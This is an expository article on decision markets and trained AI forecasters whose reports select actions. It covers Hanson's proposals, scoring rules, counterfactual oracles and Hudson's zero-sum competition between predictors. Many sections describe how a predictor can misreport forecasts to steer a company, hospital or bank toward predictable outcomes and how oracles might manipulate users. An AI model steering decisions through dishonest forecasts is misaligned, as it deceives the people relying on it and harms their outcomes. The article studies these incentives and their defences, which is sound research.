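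0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

and a market that closes early tosses the slightly worse coin.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payments can solve the problem if the market refunds bets whenever its closing price is too low. Two traders might both give a coin an even chance of reaching the price at which the market will toss it, and a 60 per cent chance of heads if it does. If the coin falls short of that price, one gives it a 20 per cent chance of heads and the other 40 per cent, so their overall estimates are 40 and 50 per cent. Under any payment rule that refunds bets on an untossed coin, a bet is worth the same to both traders, so they will bid the same despite their different overall estimates. Chen and colleagues proved the full-support theorem with the same kind of comparison. Dynomight still favours running more conditional markets, provided people treat their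 prices as sceptically as other observational statistics.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices would be badly biased in both versions of the coin example. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999. It arises when new information appears after the market sets a price but before the organisation decides, and he proposes avoiding that sequence.

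In the comments on Dynomight's essay, Dynomight asked Hanson whether he claimed that prices converge to the causal effect of an action. Hanson replied that they converge to whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision makers should use that estimate. The firing example shows that this advice doesn't hold in general, because the estimates that win bets are 89 and 116, and a board that acted on them would make the wrong choice. Hanson's position depends on his remedies, which are meant to make the estimates that win bets match the causal effects.

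### Public prices, insiders and the option to wait

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends that the organisation announce when it will decide, then base the decision solely on the prices over a short period just before that time. The board's private knowledge then doesn't affect whether it fires the head. The prices should be 105 and 100, and the board should fire.

Traders must believe the board's promise to follow the prices, because even a little discretion can keep the market favouring the wrong decision. Suppose they expect the board to keep the head if the prices favour keeping, except that in bad times there is a 10 per cent chance it will fire anyway. A firing would then happen only in bad times, so the price if fired is 85 and the price if kept is 101. These prices favour keeping the head, which is what the traders assumed. If they had instead assumed that the prices would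 favour firing, the board would have fired the head in good and bad times alike, and the correct price if fired would have been 105.

The remedy also brings back the problem of steering, because a board that always follows the closing prices is using the max decision rule.

Hanson's alternative is to let people who know what the board knows trade in the market. If a director's trades revealed that times were good, the prices would move to 125 if fired and 120 if kept. In bad times they would move to 85 and 80. The price if fired is 5 higher in both cases. But if the board keeps deciding as before, the insiders must reveal nearly everything they know. If their trades convinced the market only that times were 90 per cent likely to be good, the prices would be 105 if fired and 119.5 if kept. The ranking becomes correct only when the market is more than 98 per cent sure. Directors who trade can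 also profit by choosing the action that makes their own bets pay.

When an organisation doesn't know when it will decide, Hanson suggests holding a market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, traders would price A, B and "decide later". A ticket on tossing B today would be worth 59 cents, because no news could arrive before the toss. A ticket on waiting would be worth up to 84 cents if the organisation could learn the truth about B before deciding. This removes the bias, but each possible decision needs another set of markets with enough informed traders.

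### Randomising to measure an effect and to reward honesty

A random decision doesn't depend on whether times are good or bad, so a correlation between the two can't distort the conditional price. Hanson thinks randomly cancelling a planned change would do less harm than randomly making an unwanted one. He suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise accept.

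A reader objected that the market would have to distinguish random rejections from ordinary ones, and the firing example supports this. If the board randomly spared 5 per cent of the heads it meant to fire, the price if kept would fall only from 116 to 114.5, because most heads who kept their jobs would still do so for the usual reason. A separate price for firms whose head was spared at random would be 84, and subtracting it from the price of 89 for firms that fired their head gives the correct effect of 5. This comparison measures the effect only where the board wanted to fire, which would matter if firing helped in bad times and did harm in good ones. Random rejection also doesn't give traders a reason to be honest, since a proposal that the market rejects still has no chance of going ahead.

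To reward honest forecasts, the principal must give every action some chance of being taken and divide each payment by the chance of the action that was taken. To measure an effect, the principal must also prevent its private reasons from influencing which bets count. The board in the firing example gives both actions at least a 10 per cent chance, yet following its market would lead it to the wrong choice. Dividing payments by the overall chance of a firing, 0.5, would leave the price at 89.

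But suppose the board divided by the probability it actually used, 0.1 in good times and 0.9 in bad times. A ticket that pays the firm's value if the board fires, divided by that probability, would be worth

0.5 × 0.1 × 125/0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 85/0.9 = 105

and the matching ticket for keeping the head would be worth 100. The division that rewards honesty thus removes the confounding as well, provided that the probabilities are the true ones given everything the board knows. It also corrects early prices. If a market tosses the favoured coin 90 per cent of the time, Dynomight's coin B is worth 93 cents with ordinary refunds but 59 cents with tickets that pay $1 divided by the chance of the toss.

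A board can hardly prove what probability it had in mind, but a scheme Hanson described in 2006 removes the need to. The board rolls two dice, and if both show a one, it tosses a coin to decide whether to fire. Hanson proposed looking at prices conditional on that roll. If bets stand only when the coin decides, the prices are 105 and 100, and each action has a 1 in 72 chance of being picked by the coin. Traders' reports can't change that chance, so traders also can't gain by steering the decision. The other 35 times out of 36, the market refunds every bet, and the board can follow the prices, its own knowledge or both.

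This single scheme therefore does both jobs, and on average it pays traders in the same proportions as dividing by the probability of the action. The firm loses little here, since the coin picks the worse action only once in 72 times, at a loss of 5. But stakes would have to be 72 times larger to give traders the same expected reward as an ordinary market. Payments must be large even for the favourite, whereas dividing by a known probability needs large payments only for unlikely actions. The board must also follow the coin on the rare occasions when it matters, even if that means firing a head it would much rather keep.

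## 2017–2026: trained predictors whose reports select actions

Traders in a decision market know that someone will act on the prices, but a trained model may have no information that anyone will act on its forecasts. Such a model is a program with numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts step by step until the program's outputs score well. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model with 14 billion parameters that takes a question about a future event and outputs a probability p. Its training reward is −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This reward creates the same incentives as the quadratic rule.

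Suppose the energy company asks such a model how likely solar and wind are to succeed, then builds the plant with the higher forecast. The model's report selects the action, even if nobody designed the model to make decisions. Whether training rewards the model for steering the choice depends on where the scored outcomes come from.

### Accuracy and action selection

Boeken and colleagues write the expected score as an average over the actions and outcomes that follow from the report. With a finite number of actions, this is

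J = Σ d(a) × s(a)

where d(a) is the probability that the report leads the company to take action a, and s(a) is the expected score of the forecast for a if the company takes it. Both depend on the model's parameters, because the parameters determine the report. A small change in the parameters therefore changes J by

J′ = Σ d(a) × s′(a) + Σ d′(a) × s(a)

This is an elementary derivation using the product rule, not a theorem from their paper. The first sum, the accuracy term, measures how much the change improves the forecasts for the actions the company might take. It is zero when those forecasts are honest. The second sum, the action-selection term, measures how much the change moves the company towards actions with higher scores. It is zero if the report can't affect the choice or if every action has the same expected score.

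Suppose solar has a 0.5 chance of success and wind has a 0.05 chance, and the model earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.69 if the company chooses solar and −0.20 if it chooses wind. Under the max decision rule, the company chooses the option with the highest reported chance of success. The model can therefore raise its expected score from −0.69 to −0.20 by reporting 0.04 for solar and 0.05 for wind, which leads the company to choose wind and cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05.

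The action-selection term is hard to see under the max decision rule, because small changes in the forecasts don't affect the choice until it flips. It is easier to see if the choice responds gradually, for example if the company builds solar with a probability of one half plus half the difference between the solar and wind forecasts. An honest report then gives solar a 72.5 per cent chance of being built. The accuracy term is zero there, but lowering the solar forecast by 0.01 moves half a percentage point of probability from solar to wind, where the expected score is 0.49 higher. The report that maximises the expected score is therefore not the honest one but about 0.41 for solar and 0.12 for wind. Moving further from the truth would lose more in accuracy than it gained from steering the choice. Compared with honesty, the best report raises the expected score from −0.557 to −0.538 and lowers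 the company's chance of success from 0.376 to 0.340.

### Which training methods reward steering

A developer can fit a model to a fixed set of records showing which plants companies built and how those plants turned out. The model's forecasts can't change the records, so there is no action-selection term. Developers use the same method in the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict existing text under the logarithmic score. The plant records can still mislead a model if private knowledge influenced the past decisions, as in the example of the chief executive.

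Alternatively, the company can act on the model's forecasts, observe the outcome and, treating the action and outcome as fixed, adjust the model's parameters so that its forecast would have scored better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that for single forecasts that influence their own outcomes, the average update under this method ignores that influence and only reduces the forecast's error. By the same reasoning, when forecasts determine which action is taken, the average update keeps the accuracy term and drops the action-selection term.

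This method doesn't reward steering, but it can still leave the company with the worse plant. Suppose early bad luck leaves the solar forecast at 0.04 and the company follows the max decision rule. It builds wind every time, so the wind forecast settles at 0.05 and the solar forecast never changes. Boeken and colleagues' analysis of repeated retraining has the same limitation, since it guarantees correct forecasts only for actions that had some chance of being taken under the previous forecasts.

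In reinforcement learning on deployed results, by contrast, the model tries various reports, the company acts on each one, and training makes the high-scoring reports more likely. A report can score well because it was accurate or because it led to a predictable action. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, so the average update includes a term for each. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the corresponding conclusion for single forecasts, and also for methods that estimate the score of every possible report and choose the one with the highest estimate.

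Developers can also reward steering by choosing between finished models. Suppose a developer trains ten versions on realised outcomes, holding the action fixed in each update, and keeps the version with the best average score in use. A version that happens to steer the company towards predictable plants has an advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search over training settings, which would favour those that produce this behaviour.

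The following table shows where each method leads under the gradual decision rule, assuming plenty of data and a model that can give any pair of forecasts. The last row also assumes that the developer has many versions to choose from.

| Training method | What it rewards | Forecasts for solar and wind | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting fixed records | Accuracy | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.376 |
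| Updating on realised outcomes, with the action held fixed | Accuracy | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.376 |
| Reinforcement learning on deployed results | Accuracy and action selection | 0.41 and 0.12 | 0.340 |
| Keeping the model with the best deployed score | Accuracy and action selection | 0.41 and 0.12 | 0.340 |

### Language models trained on resolved questions

Reinforcement learning rewards steering only if the report can affect the scored events. Researchers often train language models on resolved questions, whose answers are already known. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on such questions, with a reward that combines the negative squared error with a penalty for badly formatted answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides replayable environments for training forecasters and testing them on 230 held-out events. A forecast can't change an event that is already over, so the action-selection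 term is zero even under reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) justifies these rewards in the usual way, as proper scoring rules. That justification holds for resolved questions, but it does not hold for a model that learns from the results of decisions it has influenced. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system closer to this situation, which asks a model about open questions and rewards it once the answers are known. If someone acted on those forecasts in the meantime, the action-selection term could return. It would certainly return if the energy company used reinforcement learning to improve its adviser on the results of its own investments.

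In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model answers a question and states the probability p that its answer is right. The prompt describes a score of −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. This is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule from 2010 with 1 subtracted from every score. If the model reports p honestly, its expected score is p² − 1, so it does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

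If the company asked which plant to build, and counted the answer as right only if that plant succeeded, the rule would reward good advice. If it instead asked for the most likely outcome of each plant and scored only the answer for the plant it built, a correct prediction that wind will fail would have an expected score of 0.95² − 1 = −0.10, compared with −0.75 for solar, so the same formula would reward steering the company to wind.

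### Whether a trained predictor cares what happens

There is a good argument that a predictor trained on logarithmic loss is indifferent to outcomes. When a developer fits a model to fixed records, each update raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcomes, and no update rewards it for bringing an outcome about. A model that had learned only to estimate probabilities would therefore report 0.5 for solar and 0.05 for wind whether or not anyone planned to act on the forecasts. The calculation that favours wind applies to a score maximiser, which a trained predictor need not be.

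Hubinger and colleagues agree that historical data doesn't reward influence, but argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that it doesn't teach a model to ignore influence either. The model's predictions never affected its training data, so training didn't reward it for taking their effects into account. Training wouldn't have penalised it for this either, because the data contained no cases where a prediction should have affected events but didn't. Its behaviour in use therefore depends on how it generalises. The training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and a model could learn to do the same.

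A model that chooses its predictions to maximise accuracy has an incentive to steer outcomes, even if it optimises only its current prediction. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a model would steer towards highly predictable worlds, which are not generally good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living people. They think predictive models could plausibly maximise accuracy in this way, and that this would be dangerous, but they don't assume that such models generally will.

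The derivation supports the indifference argument as far as training on fixed records is concerned. It can't tell us what a model will do in a situation that the records didn't cover. Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to steer without training that directly rewards its influence:

- It might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Selection between models, or economic competition, might favour those that steer.
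- A model trained on historical data might generalise this way when it knows that its predictions have effects.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual updates to the parameters.

A model may not learn to steer even when its score rewards steering, as Wang and Pfeiffer's lone traders showed. For example, a model that only tries solar forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 would never learn to report 0.04, even though that would score higher.

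An instruction can also give a model the goal of maximising its score, whatever its earlier training rewarded. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* explains the scoring formula and instructs the model, in capital letters, to maximise its score. This is harmless when the model can't affect the outcomes it predicts. But if its forecasts determined which action was taken, the same instruction would give it a goal it could pursue by steering that choice.

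### Forecasts that change the event they predict

A model can also influence an event directly, without anyone choosing from a list of actions. Researchers call this performative prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so the true chance of a run depends on the forecast. In their example, this chance is

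f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

when the forecast is p. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are fixed points, meaning that publishing them makes them correct. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a forecast that remains true after they have read it.

A proper scoring rule doesn't generally reward fixed points. If the score is the negative squared error, a small increase in the forecast changes the expected score at the rate

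2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

The first part corresponds to the accuracy term and the second to the action-selection term. At 90 per cent, the first part is zero and the second is 0.51, so the system can improve its score by exaggerating. It does best by announcing that a run is certain, which is false but raises the true chance to 94.6 per cent. The expected squared error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent.

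Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem in some situations. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts that rule out an outcome. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and linear effects, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, large enough to matter for many decisions.

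With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as it likes if it knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But the rule must then penalise some mistakes far more heavily than others. Suppose each change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most half as much, and the principal wants an error below 0.01. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct would penalise the same small mistake about 360 times as heavily near a probability of two-thirds as near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every such effect. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

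Training that treats the outcome as given leads to fixed points more reliably. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updates of this kind approach a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence is weak enough. The starting point determines which fixed point the model reaches, so in the banking example its forecast might settle at either 10 or 90 per cent. The training doesn't reward the model for reaching one rather than the other, but the difference matters a great deal to the bank.

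In a market whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, a trader with a small weight has little influence on the event being forecast and therefore does best with a nearly accurate report. A small weight gives less protection against misreporting in a decision market, where one small trade can change the action.

Conditional forecasts, which give a separate chance for each action, solve part of the problem. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half. In their simplified example, an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. No single forecast can then be correct, because a forecast above one half prevents the outbreak and any other forecast lets it happen. A conditional forecast can put the chance of an outbreak at 0 with distancing and 1 without it, and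 both figures are correct whatever the government decides. The forecaster no longer changes the chance of an outbreak under each action, but can still gain by influencing which action the government takes.

### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle clever enough to manipulate its users through its answers. The paper's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer.

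After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and its users shut it down before reading the answer, so persuading them can't raise the reward. The oracle does best by reporting what it would expect to happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also explains the result by noting that what happens when people read the answer has no effect on the reward.

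Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of its usual profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it predicted what each company would earn if the forecast went unpublished. For the company in the example, a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but the training did not reward accuracy after publication.

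This makes the oracle suitable for questions where the users want to know what will happen without its advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings they can prove wrong by acting on them. The outcome must also be something an automatic system can measure, such as a share price or a company's profit. The users can ask several questions at once, but after an erasure they mustn't put the same question to another oracle, because the first oracle might then base its answer on how people would react to the second one.

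The oracle can't say whether a medical treatment will work unless someone tries the treatment when an answer is erased. Similarly, if the energy company always builds solar after an erasure, the oracle will never earn anything for an accurate forecast about wind. To get honest forecasts of both plants, the company must sometimes build each one after an erasure. If it chose between them by tossing a coin, the scheme would match Hanson's 2006 proposal, with the erasure replacing the two dice. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method therefore still requires random decisions when the principal wants to compare actions.

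Rare erasures also make training slow. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure and a fair coin, the company would score each plant's forecast only once in 200 decisions. Hudson makes the same objection to random decisions generally, because very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model of the world. Users could then read every real answer, but they would depend on that model correctly predicting what happens when an answer goes unread.

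Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the answer to a short list of safe options. People read every answer, so the oracle may still be able to make an answer come true by giving it. For a choice between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice performs than the random one. Like a share of the profit, this gives the oracle an incentive to recommend a project that will do well.

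### Removing the reward for steering and testing for it

A company that can observe several outcomes from the same forecast has another option. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the model for the estimated distance between its forecast and the true probability, with a smaller distance earning more. For the quadratic score, if a fraction q of n projects succeeds after a forecast of p, the estimate is

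(q − p)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

The second part removes the error that chance alone would produce. Suppose the company builds ten solar plants after a forecast of 0.5 and six succeed. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9 = −0.017. A squared distance can't be negative, but the estimates average to the true value over many groups of projects. The expected estimate for an honest forecast is zero for both solar and wind, so wind no longer has an advantage from being more predictable. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, and it doesn't reward the model for favouring the better plant.

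A company that uses reinforcement learning can instead separate the report it acts on from the report it rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues mention an existing technique that does this, called decoupled approval. To choose a plant, the company would draw two independent reports from the same model, act on the first, and use the outcome to reward the second. The rewarded report can't have influenced the choice, so the average update contains only the accuracy term. The incentive to influence the choice would return if the developer selected between models by their deployed scores.

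If the company can define success and knows that its options are never nearly equal, it can combine a reward for success with a smaller one for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove that this strictly rewards an honest forecast of the whole distribution for the chosen action, provided the accuracy reward can't exceed the smallest possible difference in expected utility between options. For example, if the chances of success always differ by more than 0.1, the company can pay 1 for success and up to 0.1 for accuracy. This avoids Oesterheld and Conitzer's impossibility result by ruling out close choices, but it makes the model's reward depend on whether the project succeeds.

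A good score on resolved questions can't show that a model won't steer, because its forecasts couldn't affect those events. A more direct test would ask for the same conditional forecasts twice, once when they determine the action and once when a random draw has already fixed it. Lower forecasts for a good but unpredictable option in the first case would be evidence of steering. The comparison also helps to separate steering from ordinary overconfidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes has improved squared-error scores by 5 to 10 per cent, but warns that prolonged training can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. That overconfidence should appear whether or not the forecasts determine the action.

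Hudson measured how much predictors trained in a toy environment manipulated the choice of action. Some had already learned to do so when Hudson changed their training. Making the predictors compete for a fixed total score reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive for it.

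## 2023–2026: scoring predictors against each other

An energy company worried that a predictor might steer its choice could hire a second one and pay each only for being more accurate than the other. Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, first proposed this with Johannes Treutlein in 2023, and *Joint Scoring Rules* later provided the theorems and experiments. The method is meant to let the company take the best action with certainty, using a symmetric score and without giving either predictor a stake in the project.

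### Paying for the difference in accuracy

Every predictor forecasts the outcome of each action. The principal takes one action, observes the outcome and pays each predictor

payment = own score − average score of the rivals

where both scores come from the same strictly proper rule and concern only the action taken. The payments always add up to zero, so the predictors are playing a zero-sum game.

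The principal also needs a way to combine forecasts that disagree. Under Hudson's optimistic-max decision rule, the principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gave for it, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose predictors A and B both know that solar has a 0.5 chance of success and wind has a 0.25 chance. The company uses the quadratic rule, under which an error of e lowers a predictor's expected score by 2e².

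| A's forecasts (solar, wind) | B's forecasts (solar, wind) | Action taken | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Solar | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Solar | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | Wind | −0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Wind | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | Wind | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A tries the lie that worked for a lone forecaster. It fails because the company follows B's forecast of 0.5 and builds solar, which exposes A's error. Overstating wind at 0.6 changes the company's choice, but the company then tests the false forecast. If both predictors tell the same lie, as in the last two rows, neither loses anything. But either could gain by switching to the truth, by 0.18 in the fourth row and 0.245 in the fifth, so neither lie is stable.

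The version of the paper published in 2025 adds a medical example. An intensive care unit must decide whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90 per cent chance of dying without it and a 20 per cent chance with it. The outcome is easier to predict without extra care, so a lone predictor does best by claiming that the care would make death even more likely. The unit then withholds the care and never tests the claim. If a rival honestly forecasts 20 per cent, the unit gives the care, and a predictor who claimed a 95 per cent chance of death with it expects to lose 2 × 0.75² = 1.125.

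### Hudson's theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 2, states that with two or more predictors, zero-sum scores and the optimistic-max rule are jointly quasi-strictly proper. Honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and every predictor forecasts that action honestly. The theorem assumes that

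- all the predictors know the true probabilities for every action,
- each predictor cares only about its own expected payment, and
- the principal can consistently rank any two probability distributions over outcomes, with a fixed way of breaking ties.

The proof starts with a predictor that reports truthfully about every action. Its forecast is as accurate as possible whichever action the principal takes, so its expected payment is never below zero. In equilibrium, therefore, every predictor's expected payment is at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, each expected payment must be exactly zero.

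Suppose solar is the best action, but in some equilibrium a forecast makes an action look better than solar really is. The principal will take the action with the most favorable forecast, and that forecast must be false. Because the principal looks only at that forecast, any other predictor could tell the truth about the action without changing the choice. The truthful predictor would then expect a score above zero, which is impossible in equilibrium.

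Now suppose a predictor makes solar look worse than it is. A rival could report solar's true chances. No forecast for any other action looks better, so the principal would take solar and the rival would again expect more than zero. So in equilibrium nobody overstates or understates solar, and the principal takes it.

### How the rule avoids the 2010 impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm's result concerns a lone forecaster, whose honest expected score G depends on the action. Here an honest predictor with honest rivals expects G − G = 0 from every action. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the expected payment to one of two predictors is

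2 × (rival's squared error − own squared error)

An unpredictable outcome lowers both predictors' scores by the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other cancels that amount. Boeken and colleagues remove it by estimating it from several outcomes of one forecast. Hudson's rule needs only one outcome but requires a second predictor.

The formula is the same as a market scoring rule's, except that the rival's forecast replaces the old price. Traders in a decision market profit by steering the decision towards the action whose old price is most wrong. In Hudson's model, by contrast, the rival knows as much as the predictor and has its own reason to be accurate. Hudson thinks pairing off traders would make a decision market efficient too, but asks why anyone would then use a market "instead of just querying experts".

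Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that gives this guarantee for every consistent ranking of outcomes must take the zero-sum form, apart from an added amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Training that rewards each model separately for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce the right incentive.

Later papers treat zero-sum scoring as one of several fixes. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) lists it with decision scoring rules and proxy outcomes as a way to keep forecasts informative when they select the action. Della Penna calls it interchangeable with random decisions, compensation and proxies as a way to make the scored result independent of the action. That description suits proxies better than Hudson's zero-sum rule, under which the reports still determine which outcome the company observes. The rule removes only the profit from influencing that.

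### Forecasts for the actions not taken

Like the 2010 rule for a lone forecaster, zero-sum scoring doesn't penalise errors in the forecast for an action that the principal doesn't take.

Competition limits these errors somewhat. If A's forecast for wind is bad enough, B can overstate wind just enough to get it built and profit from A's larger error. Suppose solar's true chance is 0.5 and wind's is 0.45. B can get wind built by forecasting slightly more than 0.5, an error of about 0.05, so A risks a loss if it forecasts less than 0.40 for wind. But if wind's true chance is 0.25, B would have to err by slightly more than 0.25, and A's error would be smaller than that even if it forecast zero. The logarithmic rule is stricter because it penalises forecasts near zero so heavily. Under that rule, B could profit in this second case if A put wind's chance below about 8 per cent.

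Hudson also gives a rule that strictly rewards honesty about every action without requiring random decisions. If the predictors disagree about an action, the principal takes it. Otherwise, the principal takes the action they predict will turn out best. A lie about any action is therefore tested unless every predictor tells the same lie. But even the slightest honest disagreement about a terrible plant could lead the company to build it, so the rule is useful mainly as a proof that such incentives are possible.

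A more practical option is to choose at random among acceptable actions. The company might build solar with 95 per cent probability and wind with 5 per cent, but never a third plant whose forecasts suggest that it would bankrupt the company. Under mild conditions on how the probabilities respond to the forecasts, predictors forecast honestly for solar and wind in every equilibrium, and the company gives each plant the probability it would choose if it knew the truth. The company doesn't have to divide payments by these probabilities, because an honest predictor's expected payment is zero whichever plant is built. The company can therefore learn that a plant is too dangerous without ever risking building it, which the randomised decision market for traders doesn't allow.

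If the option "solar" doesn't specify a site, a predictor might still influence which site the company picks, so the company may want to list every combination of plant, site and design. Hudson shows that the company can handle such a long list by dividing it in half, asking what would happen if it continued with each half, and repeating this with the better half. For 1,000 combinations, this takes about ten comparisons. The company can also ask a predictor outside the competition which combination will be chosen, then compare that combination with all the rest in a single step.

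### When the predictors know different things

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of shared knowledge. Suppose A knows the true chances in Othman and Sandholm's market example, 0.8 for solar and 0.75 for wind, but B wrongly puts wind's chance at 0.2. B's mistake has the same effect as the low market price. A earns nothing by reporting honestly, but expects to earn 0.60 by reporting just over 0.8 for wind.

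The optimistic rule also handles honest disagreement poorly. Suppose everyone knows that solar's chance is 0.5. Wind's true chance is 0.45, but each predictor is equally likely to estimate it as 0.35 or 0.55. If their errors are independent, at least one will report 0.55 three-quarters of the time, and the company will build wind. If it averaged the forecasts, it would build wind only a quarter of the time. The harm is small here because the plants are almost equally good, which is Hudson's reason for thinking that the rule tolerates small errors.

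Hudson proves that averaging works with two predictors, provided that the principal's preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected utility meets. With three predictors, there can still be a bad equilibrium. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 for solar and 0.8 for wind, but all three predictors report 0 for solar and 0.8 for wind. If one of them switched to 1 for solar and 0 for wind, the averages would be 0.33 and 0.53, and the company would still build wind. Following one predictor drawn at random avoids this problem. In equilibrium, all the predictors then favour the same action, so the company takes the best action with certainty.

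Private information also creates the bias in Dynomight's coin example. If A's evidence puts wind at 0.35 and the company will build wind only if B's evidence is more favorable to it, A should forecast more than 0.35. Hudson leaves the case of private information open in the published paper. Hudson has elsewhere doubted that any joint rule can guarantee honesty from the start, but conjectured that repeated public forecasts could bring the predictors' beliefs together.

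The assumption that predictors are equally informed also conflicts with any need for them to do research. Equally informed predictors expect to earn nothing from their scores, so human experts would want a flat fee to take part. They could expect to earn more than the fee only by knowing more than their rivals, which would again give them a reason to steer the decision.

### Copies, collusion and outside interests

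A developer can make two predictors equally informed by using two copies of one model, but the copies will share their mistakes. If both wrongly estimate that solar has a 0.2 chance, both honestly recommend wind, and neither has an incentive to correct the estimate because the company never tests it.

Copies of a model may also fail to compete. If a copy treats the other's report as fixed, it gains 0.18 by correcting a lie about solar that both were telling. But if it expects the other's report to match its own, it expects to score zero whatever it reports. The theorem therefore depends on how a model reasons about its copies, as well as on what it knows.

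Predictors who care only about their payments have little to gain from collusion, because their combined payment is always zero and they can't take money from an honest, fully informed rival. Zero-sum scoring removes the interest in the decision that the payment creates, but predictors who have another interest in it may still gain by lying. Suppose the company pays $1,000 for each point of the score in the example of 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind. A can get wind built by forecasting just over 0.5 for it, at an expected cost of 2 × 0.25² × $1,000 = $125, so A gains by lying if wind would bring a consulting contract worth more than $125. If B also wants wind, they can both forecast just below 0.25 for solar and get wind built at no cost. Either could earn about $125 by telling the truth about solar, so the scheme holds if getting wind built is worth more than that to each of them.

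### Training predictors to compete

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility under the most favourable forecasts. Hudson trained predictors on the logarithmic score and deliberately rewarded steering by letting the training updates account for how each forecast changed the principal's choice.

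The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In the "exact" form, a predictor competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson got two slightly different forecasts from the same model by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions taken. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off at that point. Both forms of competition kept improving on all three measures, and they beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on accuracy across all actions and on utility. Hudson suggests that steering reinforces itself, because the worse the forecast for an action becomes, the more the predictor gains by keeping the principal away from it.

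In the second experiment, the predictors had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two forms of competition with removing the reward for influencing the choice. The exact form did no better than removing the reward. The dropout form reduced steering faster and further than either alternative and gave the principal higher utility, but only its advantage over removing the reward was significant.

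The product rule explains why the exact form added nothing. When the predictor competes with a fixed rival, the change in its expected payment is

Σ d(a) × s′(a) + Σ d′(a) × [s(a) − rival's s(a)]

where d(a) is the probability of action a and s(a) is the expected score for it. If the rival's forecasts are identical, the bracket is zero, which leaves only the accuracy term. Training against an exact copy is therefore almost the same as holding the action fixed.

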